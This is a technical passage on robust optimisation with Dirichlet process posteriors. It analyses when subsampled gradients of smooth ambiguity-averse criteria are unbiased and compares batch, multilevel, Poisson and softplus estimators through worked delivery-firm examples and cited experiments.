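The firm's two depots have different mixes of trips, but records from one are still informative about the other. Bariletto and colleagues handle such cases with a hierarchical Dirichlet process. Each source s has its own distribution p_s ~ DP(α_s, p_0), and the shared centre p_0 is also random, with p_0 ~ DP(α_0, H) for a fixed prior guess H.

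Sampling takes two stages. With n_s records from source s and n in total, the algorithm first draws the centre from

DP(α_0 + n, (n p_emp + α_0 H)/(α_0 + n))

where p_emp pools all the records. Given that p_0, it draws the source's own distribution from

DP(α_s + n_s, (n_s p_emp,s + α_s p_0)/(α_s + n_s))

Each source then gets its own criterion and θ. These formulas assume continuous data with no exact repeats, so we assume the firm measures its trips finely enough that every record is distinct.

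Suppose 20 of the old depot's 100 trips and 6 of the new depot's 10 trips are on the ring road. With α_s = α_0 = 10 and H split evenly between ring-road and other trips, the new depot's own records get a weight of 0.50, the pooled records 0.46 and H 0.04. The expected ring-road share at the new depot is then 0.43, which lies between the 0.60 in its own records and the 0.24 in the pooled records. As the new depot collects more trips, the weight on its own records rises toward 1.

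Both stages need a finite approximation, so a small T can inflate the variance twice, once in the shared centre and again in each source's distribution.

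## When is a sub-sampled gradient unbiased?

With 300 sampled distributions of 50 atoms each, one full gradient of the Monte Carlo criterion takes 15,000 loss evaluations and 15,000 gradient evaluations. Practical algorithms therefore use only part of the sample at each step. Whether such a step is unbiased depends on which objective it is supposed to follow, and there are three candidates:

- V̂, the average of φ(risk) over the N distributions that the learner drew at the start and keeps
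- V_T, the average of φ(risk) over all the T-atom distributions that the learner could have drawn
- V, the average of φ(risk) over the exact posterior Q

The expected value of V̂ over the initial draw is V_T for any N. A larger N brings V̂ closer to V_T, but only more atoms bring V_T closer to V. A step that is unbiased for V̂ can still lead to the wrong θ for V, because more steps on a fixed list of distributions don't improve that list.

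### Computing one distribution's risk in full

Write H_i(θ) = Σ_j w_ij h(θ, ξ_ij) for the risk under sampled distribution i. By the chain rule,

∇V̂(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i φ'(H_i(θ)) ∇H_i(θ)

Suppose the learner picks one index i uniformly at random and uses φ'(H_i)∇H_i as its gradient. Each index has probability 1/N, so the expectation equals the sum above, and the step is unbiased for V̂. Computing the weight φ'(H_i) takes T loss evaluations, and computing ∇H_i takes T gradient evaluations.

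The same gradient is also an average over all NT atoms:

∇V̂(θ) = (1/NT) Σ_i Σ_j T w_ij φ'(H_i(θ)) ∇h(θ, ξ_ij)

The learner can therefore pick a single atom uniformly and use T w_ij φ'(H_i)∇h(θ, ξ_ij), which is unbiased for V̂ too. This takes one gradient evaluation but still T loss evaluations, because H_i depends on every atom in the distribution.

Bariletto and Ho present the single-atom version as their baseline, then switch to whole distributions to save computation. With N = 300 and T = 50, a batch of 50 atoms picked at random comes from about 46 different distributions, so it needs about 2,300 loss evaluations, whereas 50 atoms from one distribution need only 50 evaluations.

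Using a whole distribution also makes the steps less noisy. At θ = 1.5, the gradient for the delivery firm is −1 for a city trip and +4 for a ring-road trip, so the average gradient is 5w − 1 when a share w of trips are on the ring road. Ignoring the weights φ', the gradient from a single trip has a standard deviation of about 2.2 under the predictive distribution. The gradient from a whole distribution drawn from the firm's original posterior, Beta(6.5, 18.5), has a standard deviation of 0.43.

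### Drawing a fresh distribution at every step

The learner doesn't have to keep a list. It can draw a new distribution p from Q at each step, use φ'(R_p)∇R_p and throw p away. As long as the losses and their gradients are bounded, the order of differentiation and averaging doesn't matter, so

E_{p~Q}[φ'(R_p(θ)) ∇R_p(θ)] = ∇E_{p~Q}[φ(R_p(θ))] = ∇V(θ)

This step is unbiased for the exact criterion, and the number of steps replaces N. It requires exact draws from Q, which are available for the firm's Beta posterior and for the Bayesian bootstrap. With a continuous prior guess p_0, the learner must use a fresh T-atom draw instead, so the step is unbiased for V_T.

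### Drawing without replacement

The algorithm that Bariletto and Ho actually run works as follows:

1. Draw N distributions with T atoms each, and choose a starting θ.
2. At the start of each pass, put all N indices in a pool.
3. Pick an index i at random from the pool, compute H_i and ∇H_i, and replace θ by θ − γ_t φ'(H_i)∇H_i, where γ_t is the step size.
4. Remove i from the pool. When the pool is empty, begin the next pass.

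They describe the step as unbiased, which is true if every index is equally likely each time. But step 4 removes indices. After the first update, the expected next gradient, given what has already happened, is

(N∇V̂(θ) − φ'(H_i(θ))∇H_i(θ))/(N − 1)

where i is the index already used. This equals ∇V̂(θ) only if distribution i happens to have the average gradient. The last step of a pass isn't random at all, because only one index remains.

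For example, suppose distributions A, B and C have risks of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, with risk gradients of +1, +1 and −1. At β = 0.25, the weighted gradients are +2.2, +7.4 and −54.6, and their average is −15.0. If the learner uses C first and θ barely moves, the expected next gradient is +4.8, which has the wrong sign.

But these errors largely cancel over a whole pass. If θ stayed fixed, the N gradients would sum to exactly N∇V̂(θ). Drawing with replacement gives this sum only on average, and N draws miss about 37 per cent of the distributions. So there are good practical reasons to draw without replacement, even though the individual steps are biased for V̂.

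The convergence proof in the same paper doesn't cover this algorithm. Bariletto and Ho assume that V̂ is convex and that the learner draws single atoms independently with replacement. They then show that the expected excess of V̂ over its minimum is at most

(‖θ_0 − θ̂‖² + σ² Σ γ_t²)/(2 Σ γ_t)

where θ̂ is the minimiser and σ² bounds the mean squared length of a single-atom gradient. The bound goes to zero when the step size eventually shrinks like 1/√t, as theirs does. But it applies to a weighted average of all the values of θ along the way, whereas the algorithm returns the last one.

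In the follow-up, Bariletto and colleagues let the index run through the list in a fixed order and still call the step an unbiased estimate of the gradient of V̂. That claim is wrong, since nothing is random once the list exists and the order is fixed. During the first pass, though, the step is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of V_T, because each distribution the learner reaches is independent of the current θ, as if the learner had just drawn it. The same holds for the first pass of the algorithm without replacement. From the second pass on, θ depends on every distribution in the list, so this argument no longer applies.

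### When a batch supplies the risk inside φ'

If a distribution has very many atoms, computing even one risk in full is expensive. The obvious shortcut is to draw b atoms from p according to their weights and average their losses, which gives a batch risk r_b. Its expected value is R_p, and the expected value of ∇r_b is ∇R_p. The plug-in estimate puts the batch risk into φ' in place of the exact one:

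φ'(r_b(θ)) ∇r_b(θ)

By the chain rule, this is the gradient of φ(r_b). Averaging over batches and distributions shows that the step is unbiased for

W_b(θ) = E_{p~Q} E[φ(r_b(θ)) | p]

which is the average of φ over batch risks. Because φ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives E[φ(r_b) | p] ≥ φ(R_p), so W_b is at least as large as V at every θ. If p comes from a fixed list or a T-atom draw, the same comparison holds with V̂ or V_T in place of V.

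Larger batches always bring W_b closer to V. The average of b losses equals the average of the b averages that each leave out one loss, so Jensen's inequality gives E[φ(r_b)] ≤ E[φ(r_{b−1})].

Suppose a distribution gives losses of 0 and 1 with equal probability, so that its risk is 0.5. At β = 0.25, the correct value of exp(risk/β) is e², or about 7.4. For a batch of b independent draws, the expected value is

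E[exp(r_b/β)] = ((1 + exp(4/b))/2)^b

The last column of the table converts these values back into units of loss by taking the logarithm and multiplying by β:

| Batch size b | Expected exp(batch risk/β) | In units of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.8 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 11.9 | 0.62 |
| 16 | 8.4 | 0.53 |
| 64 | 7.6 | 0.51 |
| Exact risk | 7.4 | 0.50 |

The formula works for any loss. With an exponential φ and independent draws from p,

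β log E[exp(r_b/β)] = βb log E_p[exp(h/(βb))]

The right-hand side is the tilted risk of p at temperature βb. At b = 1, the learner just tilts individual examples. As b grows, the tilt on examples weakens, and only the weighting of distributions remains.

If the firm knows that exactly 20 per cent of its trips use the ring road, it has no uncertainty about the distribution, and V selects θ = 1.5 at every β. With β = 0.25, plug-in steps instead lead to θ of about 1.37, 1.41, 1.46 and 1.49 for batches of 1, 4, 16 and 64. The method is meant to guard against uncertainty about the distribution, but plug-in steps make it guard against differences between individual trips.

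Taking more steps doesn't remove this error. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (Rainforth, Cornish and colleagues, 2017) shows that when averaging a curved function of an estimated average, both the number of outer samples (here, distributions) and the number of inner samples (here, atoms) must generally go to infinity. If the function is smooth and computation is split optimally between the two, 1,000 times more computation reduces the mean squared error by a factor of about 100, compared with 1,000 for ordinary Monte Carlo.

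The same limit appears in training. *Debiasing Conditional Stochastic Optimization* (2023) bounds the average squared gradient of the true objective along a run of plug-in steps. Two terms in the bound vanish with more steps and a smaller step size, but a third, proportional to 1/b, is unaffected by these changes.

### Two independent batches

The plug-in step uses the same atoms for the weight and the gradient, so random errors in the two are correlated. A natural remedy is to draw two independent batches from p, and use φ'(r_b)∇r'_b, where r'_b is the risk of the second batch. Given p, the expectation now factorises:

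E[φ'(r_b) ∇r'_b | p] = E[φ'(r_b) | p] · ∇R_p

This is correct for every p if E[φ'(r_b) | p] = φ'(R_p), which holds when φ' is a straight line, so φ is quadratic. No other smooth φ works for all distributions. If b = 1 and losses of a and c are equally likely, the condition requires φ' at the midpoint of a and c to equal the average of φ'(a) and φ'(c). Only a straight line satisfies this for every a and c.

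For non-negative losses, a suitable choice is

φ(t) = t + t²/(2β), with φ'(t) = 1 + t/β

For the distribution with losses 0 and 1, the correct weight at β = 0.25 is 1 + 0.5/0.25 = 3. A single draw gives a weight of 1 or 5, which averages 3. If the same batch were used to estimate both the weight and the gradient, the objective would contain an extra term, Var_p(h)/(2βb), which penalizes the variance of the loss within each distribution.

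With a quadratic φ, the learner can even follow the exact criterion V without constructing a distribution. It needs only two data points ξ and ξ' that are independent draws from the same random p:

(1 + h(θ, ξ)/β) ∇h(θ, ξ')

Bariletto and Ho recall a standard way to generate such points from a Dirichlet process, the Blackwell–MacQueen urn. For the posterior, it draws ξ from the predictive distribution, then sets ξ' equal to ξ with probability 1/(α + n + 1) and otherwise draws ξ' afresh from the predictive distribution. Each step takes one loss evaluation and one gradient evaluation, and there is no truncation error. However, the gradient estimate is noisy, because the copies distinguish V from φ applied to the average risk, and with 10,000 observations they occur only about once in 10,000 steps.

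A polynomial φ of higher degree needs more draws. *Unbiased Multilevel Monte Carlo methods for intractable distributions* (2022) uses the fact that the product of k independent unbiased estimates of a mean is an unbiased estimate of the mean's k-th power. So if φ has degree k, the learner needs up to k − 1 draws for φ' and one more for the gradient. *Addressing nonlinearities in Monte Carlo* (2016) similarly matches the number of independent draws to the degree of each term. An exponential φ has no finite degree, so removing the bias takes a random number of draws or a multilevel scheme.

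Using two independent batches with an exponential φ removes only part of the bias. Each distribution contributes a step in the correct average direction, ∇R_p. For the firm that knows its ring-road share, the expected step is zero at θ = 1.5 for every batch size, whereas the single-batch version drifts to a lower value. The weights are still too large on average, by an amount that depends on how much the loss varies within each distribution. At b = 4 and β = 0.25, the distribution with losses 0 and 1 gets an average weight of 11.9, while one with a constant loss of 0.5 gets the correct 7.4, although both have the same risk. When θ has several components, the average step need not be the gradient of any objective.

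### Normalised weights and the opposite bias

So far the weights φ'(R_p) have been unnormalised. Dividing exponential weights by their average avoids enormous steps and gives the gradient of the entropic value L_β, which is a ratio of two expectations:

∇L_β(θ) = E_Q[exp(R_p/β) ∇R_p] / E_Q[exp(R_p/β)]

*Multilevel Stochastic Gradient Descent for Risk-Averse PDE-Constrained Optimization* (2026) writes the gradient of its entropic objective as a ratio, for control problems governed by differential equations with random inputs. Dividing an unbiased estimate of the numerator by an unbiased estimate of the denominator doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the ratio.

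Suppose the learner draws k distributions, computes their risks R_1, …, R_k exactly, and gives each a weight proportional to exp(R_i/β), with the weights adding up to one. The resulting step is the gradient of β log((1/k) Σ exp(R_i/β)), so it is unbiased for the average of that quantity over samples. The logarithm is concave, so Jensen's inequality now works in the other direction:

E[β log((1/k) Σ exp(R_i/β))] ≤ β log E_Q[exp(R_p/β)] = L_β(θ)

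The learner is therefore following an objective that is too low. With k = 1, the only weight is always one, and the step follows the plain average risk with no caution at all. For A, B and C at β = 0.25, drawing k of them with replacement gives:

| Distributions drawn, k | Average sampled value | Average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | +0.33 |
| 2 | 0.65 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.71 | −0.39 |
| Exact | 0.77 | −0.70 |

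On average, gradient descent moves θ in the wrong direction with one distribution per step and barely moves it with two. The unnormalised step points in the right direction even for a single draw, but its size ranges from 2.2 to 54.6.

*On the KL-Divergence-based Robust Satisficing Model* (2024) describes the same dilemma for weights on individual examples: estimating the normalising sum from a batch causes bias, while leaving it out can cause numerical errors. The paper's objective includes a fixed target τ, so exp(h/β) becomes exp((h − τ)/β). The analogous change to V multiplies every weight by the constant exp(−τ/β), so the gradient remains unbiased for a multiple of V. For A, B and C, setting τ to the exact entropic value would change the three steps to +0.10, +0.35 and −2.55, which average −0.70. This argument holds only if τ is fixed before the draw. If the learner sets τ to the largest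 risk in each batch, the multiplier becomes random and the gradient is biased again.

Most DRO methods that weight examples have this downward bias when they use batches. Levy and colleagues prove that the worst-case value computed on a random batch is, on average, no higher than the value on the full distribution. For example, at θ = 1.5 and a ring-road share of 0.2, the firm's conditional value at risk over the worst fifth of trips is 1. In a batch of five trips, the worst fifth is a single trip. The batch has a 33 per cent chance of containing no ring-road trip, in which case its largest loss is only 0.25, so the average over batches is 0.75.

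Ratio bias also occurs in other fields. *Machine Learning the Entropy to Estimate Free Energy Differences without Sampling Transitions* (2025) uses a neural network to estimate mutual information, a measure of dependence between variables, and the batch gradient has an average of exponentials in its denominator. The paper uses large batches to make the denominator less noisy and calls this "bias-free", but a larger finite batch only reduces the bias. In one experiment on KL-penalised DRO, *Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* (2025) compares the usual batch estimator with a new alternative. The two perform comparably at a batch size of 1,000, as one would expect if the usual estimator's bias had become small, although larger batches also reduce the noise.

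The two biases can occur together. In *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers*, Iqbal and Rainforth (2026) consider a smoothed worst case over a finite set of rules that other people might use to act on experimental data. They include every rule in the sum but estimate its risk by simulation, and they note that the resulting gradient is biased but consistent as the number of simulations grows. If the same simulations are used for the weights and the gradients, the estimated objective is biased upward because the log-sum-exp function is convex in the risks. A learner that samples a few distributions and also estimates each risk from a few atoms has an upward bias from the atoms and a downward bias from the distributions, and which is larger depends on the problem. With one distribution and one atom, the normalised weight is one, and the result is again the plain average.

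The table gives the number of loss evaluations plus gradient evaluations per step. A "stored" distribution is one of the N in the fixed list.

| Scheme | Objective for which the step is unbiased | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One stored distribution, drawn with replacement, full risk | V̂ | T + T |
| One stored atom, full risk of its distribution | V̂ | T + 1 |
| Fresh T-atom distribution at each step | V_T | T + T |
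| Fresh Bayesian bootstrap draw (α = 0) | V | n + n |
| Stored distributions without replacement | V_T in the first pass; generally none in later passes | T + T |
| One batch for both φ' and the gradient, p drawn from Q | W_b, which is at least V | b + b |
| Two independent batches, quadratic φ, p drawn from Q | V | b + b |
| Two data points from the urn, quadratic φ | V | 1 + 1 |
| Two independent batches, exponential φ | Generally none | b + b |
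| Normalised weights over k fresh T-atom distributions | Average of the sampled entropic value, which is at most the exact one for T-atom draws | kT + kT |

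## How can the bias be removed or kept small?

Larger samples of atoms and distributions reduce both kinds of bias (the inflated weights and the lost caution). A learner can enlarge the samples during training. In a portfolio problem, *Optimized Certainty Equivalent Risk Minimization Using Samples* (2026) minimises an entropic risk with k draws at step k. The bias fades as k grows, but the first 1,000 steps take about 500,000 draws. Other methods try to avoid using so many draws.

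### A batch of random size

For a distribution p, let A(S) = exp(average loss in S/β) be the weight computed from a batch S of its atoms. In the earlier example with equally likely losses of 0 and 1 and β = 0.25, A(S) averages 27.8 when S is a single atom, and each doubling of the batch brings the average closer to the correct weight of 7.4. The correct weight is therefore 27.8 plus an infinite series of corrections, one for each doubling: −10.2, −5.6, −2.5, −1.1 and so on.

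Randomised multilevel Monte Carlo estimates this sum by computing one randomly chosen correction at each step:

1. Draw one atom ξ_0 and compute A(ξ_0).
2. Draw a level J = 1, 2, 3, … with P(J = j) = (1 − q)q^(j−1).
3. Draw a new batch S of 2^J atoms and split it into halves S_1 and S_2.
4. Compute D_J = A(S) − ½[A(S_1) + A(S_2)].
5. Use W = A(ξ_0) + D_J/P(J) as the weight.

Dividing by the probability makes up for how rarely each level occurs. Let a_j be the expected value of A for 2^j atoms. Each half contains 2^(j−1) atoms, so D_j has expectation a_j − a_(j−1), and

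E[W] = a_0 + Σ_j P(J = j) · (a_j − a_(j−1))/P(J = j) = a_0 + (a_1 − a_0) + (a_2 − a_1) + … = exp(R_p/β)

All the intermediate terms cancel. Multiplying W by the gradient at another independent atom gives an unbiased step for V.

q must keep both the expected computation and the variance finite. Level j uses 2^j atoms, so the expected computation contains the sum of 2^j q^j, which is finite only if q < 1/2. The variance contains the sum of E[D_j²]/P(J = j). Since A is smooth, the leading errors of the two halves cancel, so D_j is of order 2^(−j) and its square is of order 4^(−j). The variance is therefore finite only if q > 1/4. If S were compared with just one of its halves, D_j would be of order 2^(−j/2), and no value of q would satisfy both conditions.

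Even a finite variance can be very large. In the example, with q = 2^(−3/2), or about 0.35, W uses 5.4 atoms on average and has the correct mean of 7.4, but its standard deviation is about 41. W can also be negative. If ξ_0 has a loss of 0 and a level-one batch contains one loss of each kind, W is about −31, and the step moves θ towards a higher risk under p.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) has kinks, so the squared differences may fall only in proportion to 2^(−j). Levy and colleagues therefore set q = 1/2 and cap the batch size at b. Their estimate is unbiased for the objective that batches of size b would give. With a smallest batch size of b_0, it uses b_0(1 + log₂(b/b_0)) examples on average, or 110 for b_0 = 10 and b = 10,240.

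In *Stochastic Bias-Reduced Gradient Methods*, Asi, Carmon and colleagues (2021) apply the same idea to whole runs of gradient descent. They combine runs of random length 2^J into a nearly unbiased estimate of a minimiser. The variance grows only with the logarithm of the longest run's length, but the higher moments are unbounded, so extreme values can occur. They present the estimator as a tool for proofs and leave open whether it is useful in practice.

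### How much bias do ordinary batches leave?

Levy and colleagues studied weights on individual examples, where a batch understates the worst case. For losses between 0 and B, they bounded the bias and the number of gradient evaluations needed to come within ε of the optimum. Up to constants and logarithms:

| Objective | Bias with b examples | Evaluations with their best method |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR over the worst fraction κ | B/√(κb) | 1/(κε²) |
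| Chi-square ball of radius ρ | B√((1 + ρ)/b) | ρ/ε³ |
| Chi-square penalty of strength λ | B²/(λb) | 1/(λε²) |

None of these counts depends on the number of examples n, whereas a full-batch method needs about n/ε² evaluations. Levy and colleagues proved that no method can improve on these counts in the worst case for CVaR or the chi-square penalty. For the ball, the count of ρ/ε³ is above the best known lower bound of ρ/ε². The multilevel gradient can have unbounded variance in that case, so Levy and colleagues minimise the penalised objective over θ and λ together, restricting λ to one narrow range at a time.

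The bias matters little for the chi-square penalty. If no weight would be negative, the penalised objective equals the average loss plus Var(h)/(2λ). The variance within a batch of b independent examples is, on average, 1 − 1/b times the full variance, so using batches is equivalent to multiplying λ by b/(b − 1), an increase of 11 per cent for b = 10. An analyst who tunes λ on held-out data would hardly notice the difference. Levy and colleagues likewise found that the minimisers of the batch and full objectives were closer than their worst-case bounds suggested.

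Their experiments trained linear classifiers on features from pretrained neural networks. One used 60,000 handwritten digits mixed with 600 typed ones, and the other used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. To come within 2 per cent of the optimal objective, the full-batch method needed 27 to 36 times as many gradient evaluations as batches of 50 to 5,000 on ImageNet, and 9 to 16 times as many on the digits. With the chi-square penalty, the results were:

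| Method | ImageNet: passes through data | Minutes | Digits: passes through data | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 10 | 7 | 850 | Not reached | Not reached |
| Batch of 50 | 5 | 116 | 107 | 24 |
| Batch of 500 | 5 | 29 | 104 | 5.8 |
| Batch of 5,000 | 5 | 16.5 | 131 | 4.4 |
| Multilevel, b_0 = 10 | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| Full batch | 180 | 380 | 1,680 | 37 |

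Levy and colleagues describe the bias as negligible for batches as small as 10. The ImageNet results fit that description, but on the digits dataset, training with batches of 10 never came within 2 per cent of the optimum, so 50 looks like a safer minimum. The multilevel estimator avoids the bias, but its variance slowed training so much that it failed to come within 2 per cent of the optimum on either dataset.

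The robust objectives also improved results for the groups they were meant to help. On the digits, the loss on the worst subgroup was 17.5 to 27 per cent lower than with ordinary training. Accuracy on the ten worst ImageNet classes rose by about 4 points, while average accuracy fell by about 1 point.

Ghosh and Squillante (2020), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation for Distributionally Robust Learning*, viewed multilevel gradients more favourably. Their zero-bias method draws examples without replacement, and its highest level is the full dataset, so the sum of corrections ends exactly at the full gradient. They recommend q between 1/4 and 1/2.

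Their variance guarantee assumes that the variance of a batch gradient falls like 1/b. The lower limit of 1/4 also requires the errors of the two halves to cancel. The 1/b assumption can fail, since Levy and colleagues construct problems with a chi-square ball in which the variance doesn't fall with b at all.

Ghosh and Squillante compared the zero-bias method with fixed batches and with an earlier method that gradually enlarges its batches. On 5,830 protein sequences from an HIV dataset, bias had little effect with fixed batches, and the extra variance slowed the zero-bias method. On about 800,000 Reuters news articles, fixed batches settled on a worse solution than the other two methods, and the zero-bias method was the faster of the two.

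In the full comparison on 14 datasets, the zero-bias method had a higher average test error than growing batches on every dataset, although some of the differences were within the margin of error. It took less computing time on 11 of the 14, including the news articles, where it took 441 seconds and growing batches took 543. These results suggest that removing the bias can save time on large datasets, but they don't show that it improves the final model.

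### Learning the normalising constant

The bias from normalising over a few distributions has a neater solution. The entropic value is also the minimum over a single extra number s:

L_β(θ) = min over s of { s + β E_Q[exp((R_p(θ) − s)/β)] − β }

Setting the derivative with respect to s to zero gives E_Q[exp((R_p − s)/β)] = 1, so the best s is L_β(θ). The expectation is no longer inside a logarithm, so one distribution drawn from Q gives unbiased gradient estimates for both θ and s.

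The extra number s replaces the fixed target τ described earlier, so there is no need to guess a good value before training. But if s starts at 0, the first weights are as large as the unnormalised ones, and smaller values of β make this problem far worse.

*Improved Stochastic Optimization of LogSumExp* limits the weights by replacing the exponential with a softplus function, which grows exponentially at first and then in a straight line. In the notation used here, its update is

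w = 1/(ω + exp((s − R_p(θ))/β))

θ ← θ − γ w ∇R_p(θ)

s ← s − γ(1 − w)

where ω is a small positive number. The weight can never exceed 1/ω, and ω = 0 gives back the exponential. The gradients are unbiased for the softplus objective, which is slightly lower than the entropic value. For A, B and C at β = 0.25, its minimum over s is 0.737 for ω = 0.1 and 0.763 for ω = 0.01, compared with the exact 0.766. The learner therefore accepts a small, known bias in return for a limit on the weights.

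The first analysis of this method bounds the error after t steps by a multiple of 1/(ω√t) + ω, so the best choice of ω gives an error of order t^(−1/4). Iashchinskaia and Gladin (2026), in *Scalable Cox Regression via Grouped Risk Sets and Sharper LogSumExp Rates*, improved this to t^(−1/2) for smooth convex losses. They used the smoothness of the objective to control the noise, where the older analysis allowed every gradient to be as large as 1/ω permits. Reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times as many steps under the new bound, compared with 10,000 times under the old one. With a strongly convex penalty on θ, they also proved that the squared distance of the last θ from the softplus minimiser falls like (log t)/t.

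The constants depend on how unequal the weights are. For one normalising constant, the measure is

Γ = E_Q[exp(2R_p/β)] / (E_Q[exp(R_p/β)])²

at its largest over θ, and the convex result requires at least 64Γ² steps. Γ is 2.2 for A, B and C at the current θ, which corresponds to about 310 steps. But if one of 300 stored distributions has nearly all the weight, Γ is close to 300 and the requirement is about 5.8 million steps. A better rate therefore doesn't make training close to the hard worst case cheap.

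Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometry-Aware Efficient Algorithm for Compositional Entropic Risk Minimization*, use the exact exponential form for objectives that contain many such logarithms. They developed their method, SCENT, partly because earlier algorithms could fail to converge. According to Iashchinskaia and Gladin, SCENT also has an error of order t^(−1/2), but its bound depends on variances that accumulate during the run, so the analyst can't calculate the bound in advance.

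Tyurin, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *LongTails*, used AI agents to search for better guarantees across optimisation and verified every result with the proof checker Lean. Their results include a bound for the same class of entropic problems, which they compare with SCENT and with ordinary projected gradient descent on θ and the extra variables. Such a bound establishes how many queries are enough for some algorithm to reach a given accuracy, but not how long the algorithm takes to run.

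Some objectives, such as DRO with a Sinkhorn distance (a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance), need a separate extra variable for each data point. *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) solves for this variable in an inner loop. Its method needs on the order of δ^(−4) gradient evaluations to bring the average gradient length below δ. However, the theorem requires an inner batch size proportional to the number of outer steps, so longer runs need more work per step.

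The extra variable s corrects only the normalisation. If the learner estimates R_p from a few atoms and puts that estimate into w, the exponential still inflates the weight.

### Remembering earlier batches

To correct the inflation, the learner can give each stored distribution its own variable. The exponential φ is a maximum of straight lines:

φ(R) = max over w > 0 of { wR − βw log w + βw − β }

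The maximum is at w = exp(R/β), the soft worst-case weight. Minimising V̂ is therefore equivalent to solving a saddle problem in which the learner minimises over θ and maximises over one weight w_i for each stored distribution. The risk R appears only in the linear term wR, so a single atom gives unbiased gradients for the saddle problem.

With u_i = β log w_i, the derivative with respect to w_i is H_i − u_i, where H_i is the risk under distribution i. Moving u_i a little in that direction turns it into a running average of batch risks. The update is

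u_i ← (1 − a)u_i + a r_b(θ)

θ ← θ − γ exp(u_i/β) ∇r_b(θ)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. This is stochastic compositional optimisation, which Qi and colleagues applied to KL-penalised DRO in 2021.

If θ does not change, the running average has the same variance as the average over a single batch of b(2 − a)/a atoms. For b = 4 and a = 0.1, that is 76 atoms. In the 0-and-1 example, the average weight drops from 11.9 to about 7.6, close to the correct 7.4, although each step still uses only four atoms.

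But θ changes during training, and u_i is updated only when distribution i is drawn. With 300 stored distributions, ten updates of u_i take about 3,000 steps, so the average includes risks computed at much older values of θ. With a larger a, u_i follows θ more closely but averages away less noise. The method also can't help when every step draws a new distribution, since no distribution is drawn twice.

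There is a theoretical reason to apply this method to V̂ rather than to the entropic value. Iashchinskaia and Gladin note that single-loop methods achieve near-optimal rates when the outer function is convex and never decreases. The exponential φ satisfies this condition, but the logarithm in L_β is concave. However, V̂ has unnormalised weights, which require small steps.

### A Poisson number of atoms

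The exponential weight also has an unbiased estimate that needs neither stored averages nor corrections between batches. Choose a number c below every possible loss and expand the exponential as a power series:

exp(R_p/β) = exp(c/β) · Σ_k (1/k!) · ((R_p − c)/β)^k

A product of k independent values of (h − c)/β has expectation ((R_p − c)/β)^k. If the number of factors K is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean m, K takes the value k with probability exp(−m)m^k/k!, which supplies the 1/k! in the series. After drawing K atoms from p and one further atom ξ', the learner uses

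W = exp(m + c/β) · Π_{k=1}^K (h(θ, ξ_k) − c)/(βm)

θ ← θ − γ W ∇h(θ, ξ')

The factors of m cancel in the expectation, so E[W] = exp(R_p/β). If p is an exact draw from Q, the step is unbiased for V. It takes m loss evaluations on average and one gradient evaluation, and W is never negative.

The noise depends on c and m. For given values of both,

E[W²] = exp(m + 2c/β + E_p[(h − c)²]/(β²m))

which is smallest when m = √(E_p[(h − c)²])/β. In the 0-and-1 example, c = 0 gives m = 2.8 and a standard deviation of 15. Lowering c to −15.5 raises m to 64 and reduces the standard deviation to 1.9. Lowering c therefore works like enlarging a batch, but introduces no bias.

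When β is small compared with the spread of the losses, any estimate of the exponential from a few atoms is very noisy. Carmon and Hausler (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Ball Oracle Acceleration*, keep the noise under control by estimating only a change in the weight. They compute every risk exactly at a reference point θ̄ and draw a distribution in proportion to its weight there. At a nearby θ, they use multilevel Monte Carlo to estimate the correction

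exp((R_p(θ) − R_p(θ̄))/β)

If the loss changes by at most G per unit of distance, then no loss changes by more than β within β/G of θ̄, so the correction lies between 1/e and e. Its estimate then has bounded variance and uses a constant number of atoms on average, however many the distribution contains. When θ moves further away, the learner has to recompute all the risks at a new reference point, and this happens more often when β is smaller.

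### Choosing between bias and variance

For the distribution with losses 0 and 1 at β = 0.25, the estimates of the weight compare as follows:

| Estimate | Average number of atoms | Average weight | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 4 | 4 | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| One multilevel estimate | 5.4 | 7.4 | 41 |
| Batch of 64 | 64 | 7.6 | 1.9 |
| Average of 12 multilevel estimates | 65 | 7.4 | 12 |
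| Poisson, m = 64 | 64 | 7.4 | 1.9 |

Noise averages out over many steps, but bias does not. If θ barely moved, the average of the multilevel weights would become more accurate than the average from batches of 4 after about 70 steps. To become more accurate than batches of 64, it would need about 2,400 steps, each using 12 multilevel estimates. A small bias is therefore preferable in a short run or when the batches are fairly large. The Poisson estimate avoids this tradeoff in this example because it has no bias and is no noisier than a batch of the same size.

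An error in the weights matters only if it changes their proportions, because doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling the step size. To judge whether a bias is small, the learner should therefore compare it with the caution the criterion is meant to add, rather than with the loss itself.

Normalising over k distributions passes this test easily. To second order, it keeps a fraction 1 − 1/k of the caution, so using 20 distributions per step loses only about 5 per cent of it, and a slightly lower β would restore that loss.

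Using one batch of b atoms for both the weight and the gradient can create a bias larger than the intended caution. The bias adds about Var_p(h)/(2βb) to the objective, while the caution in V is Var(h)/(2β(α + n + 1)). For the delivery firm with 100 trips, α close to 0, θ = 1.5 and β = 1, a batch of 50 atoms adds 0.0009, twice the intended 0.00045. Reducing the bias to a tenth of the caution would take a batch of about 1,000 atoms, ten times the size of the firm's dataset.

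Drawing a second, independent batch for the gradient removes most of the bias. The first batch still inflates the weights, but by nearly the same factor for every plausible share of ring-road trips. For two batches of 50, the inflation changes the relative weights of different shares by only about half a per cent of the intended effect. With so little bias left, an unbiased multilevel weight would remove almost no error and add much more noise. The remaining bias grows as βb falls, reaching about 9 per cent for β = 0.25 and b = 10. A Poisson estimate then becomes more attractive.

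## Does the method predict better on new data?

Minimising the smooth criterion V is useful only if the resulting θ has low risk under the true distribution p_*. Bariletto and Ho support their method with theorems, three simulations and three real datasets. Bariletto and colleagues later added more experiments, including one in which the method did worse than ordinary least squares.

### How far V can be from the true risk

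The theorems assume that every loss lies between 0 and some number K. Let M_φ be the largest slope of φ on that range, γ the largest coefficient of ambiguity aversion φ''/φ', and Δ_n the largest gap between the empirical and true risk over all θ. Then, for every θ at once,

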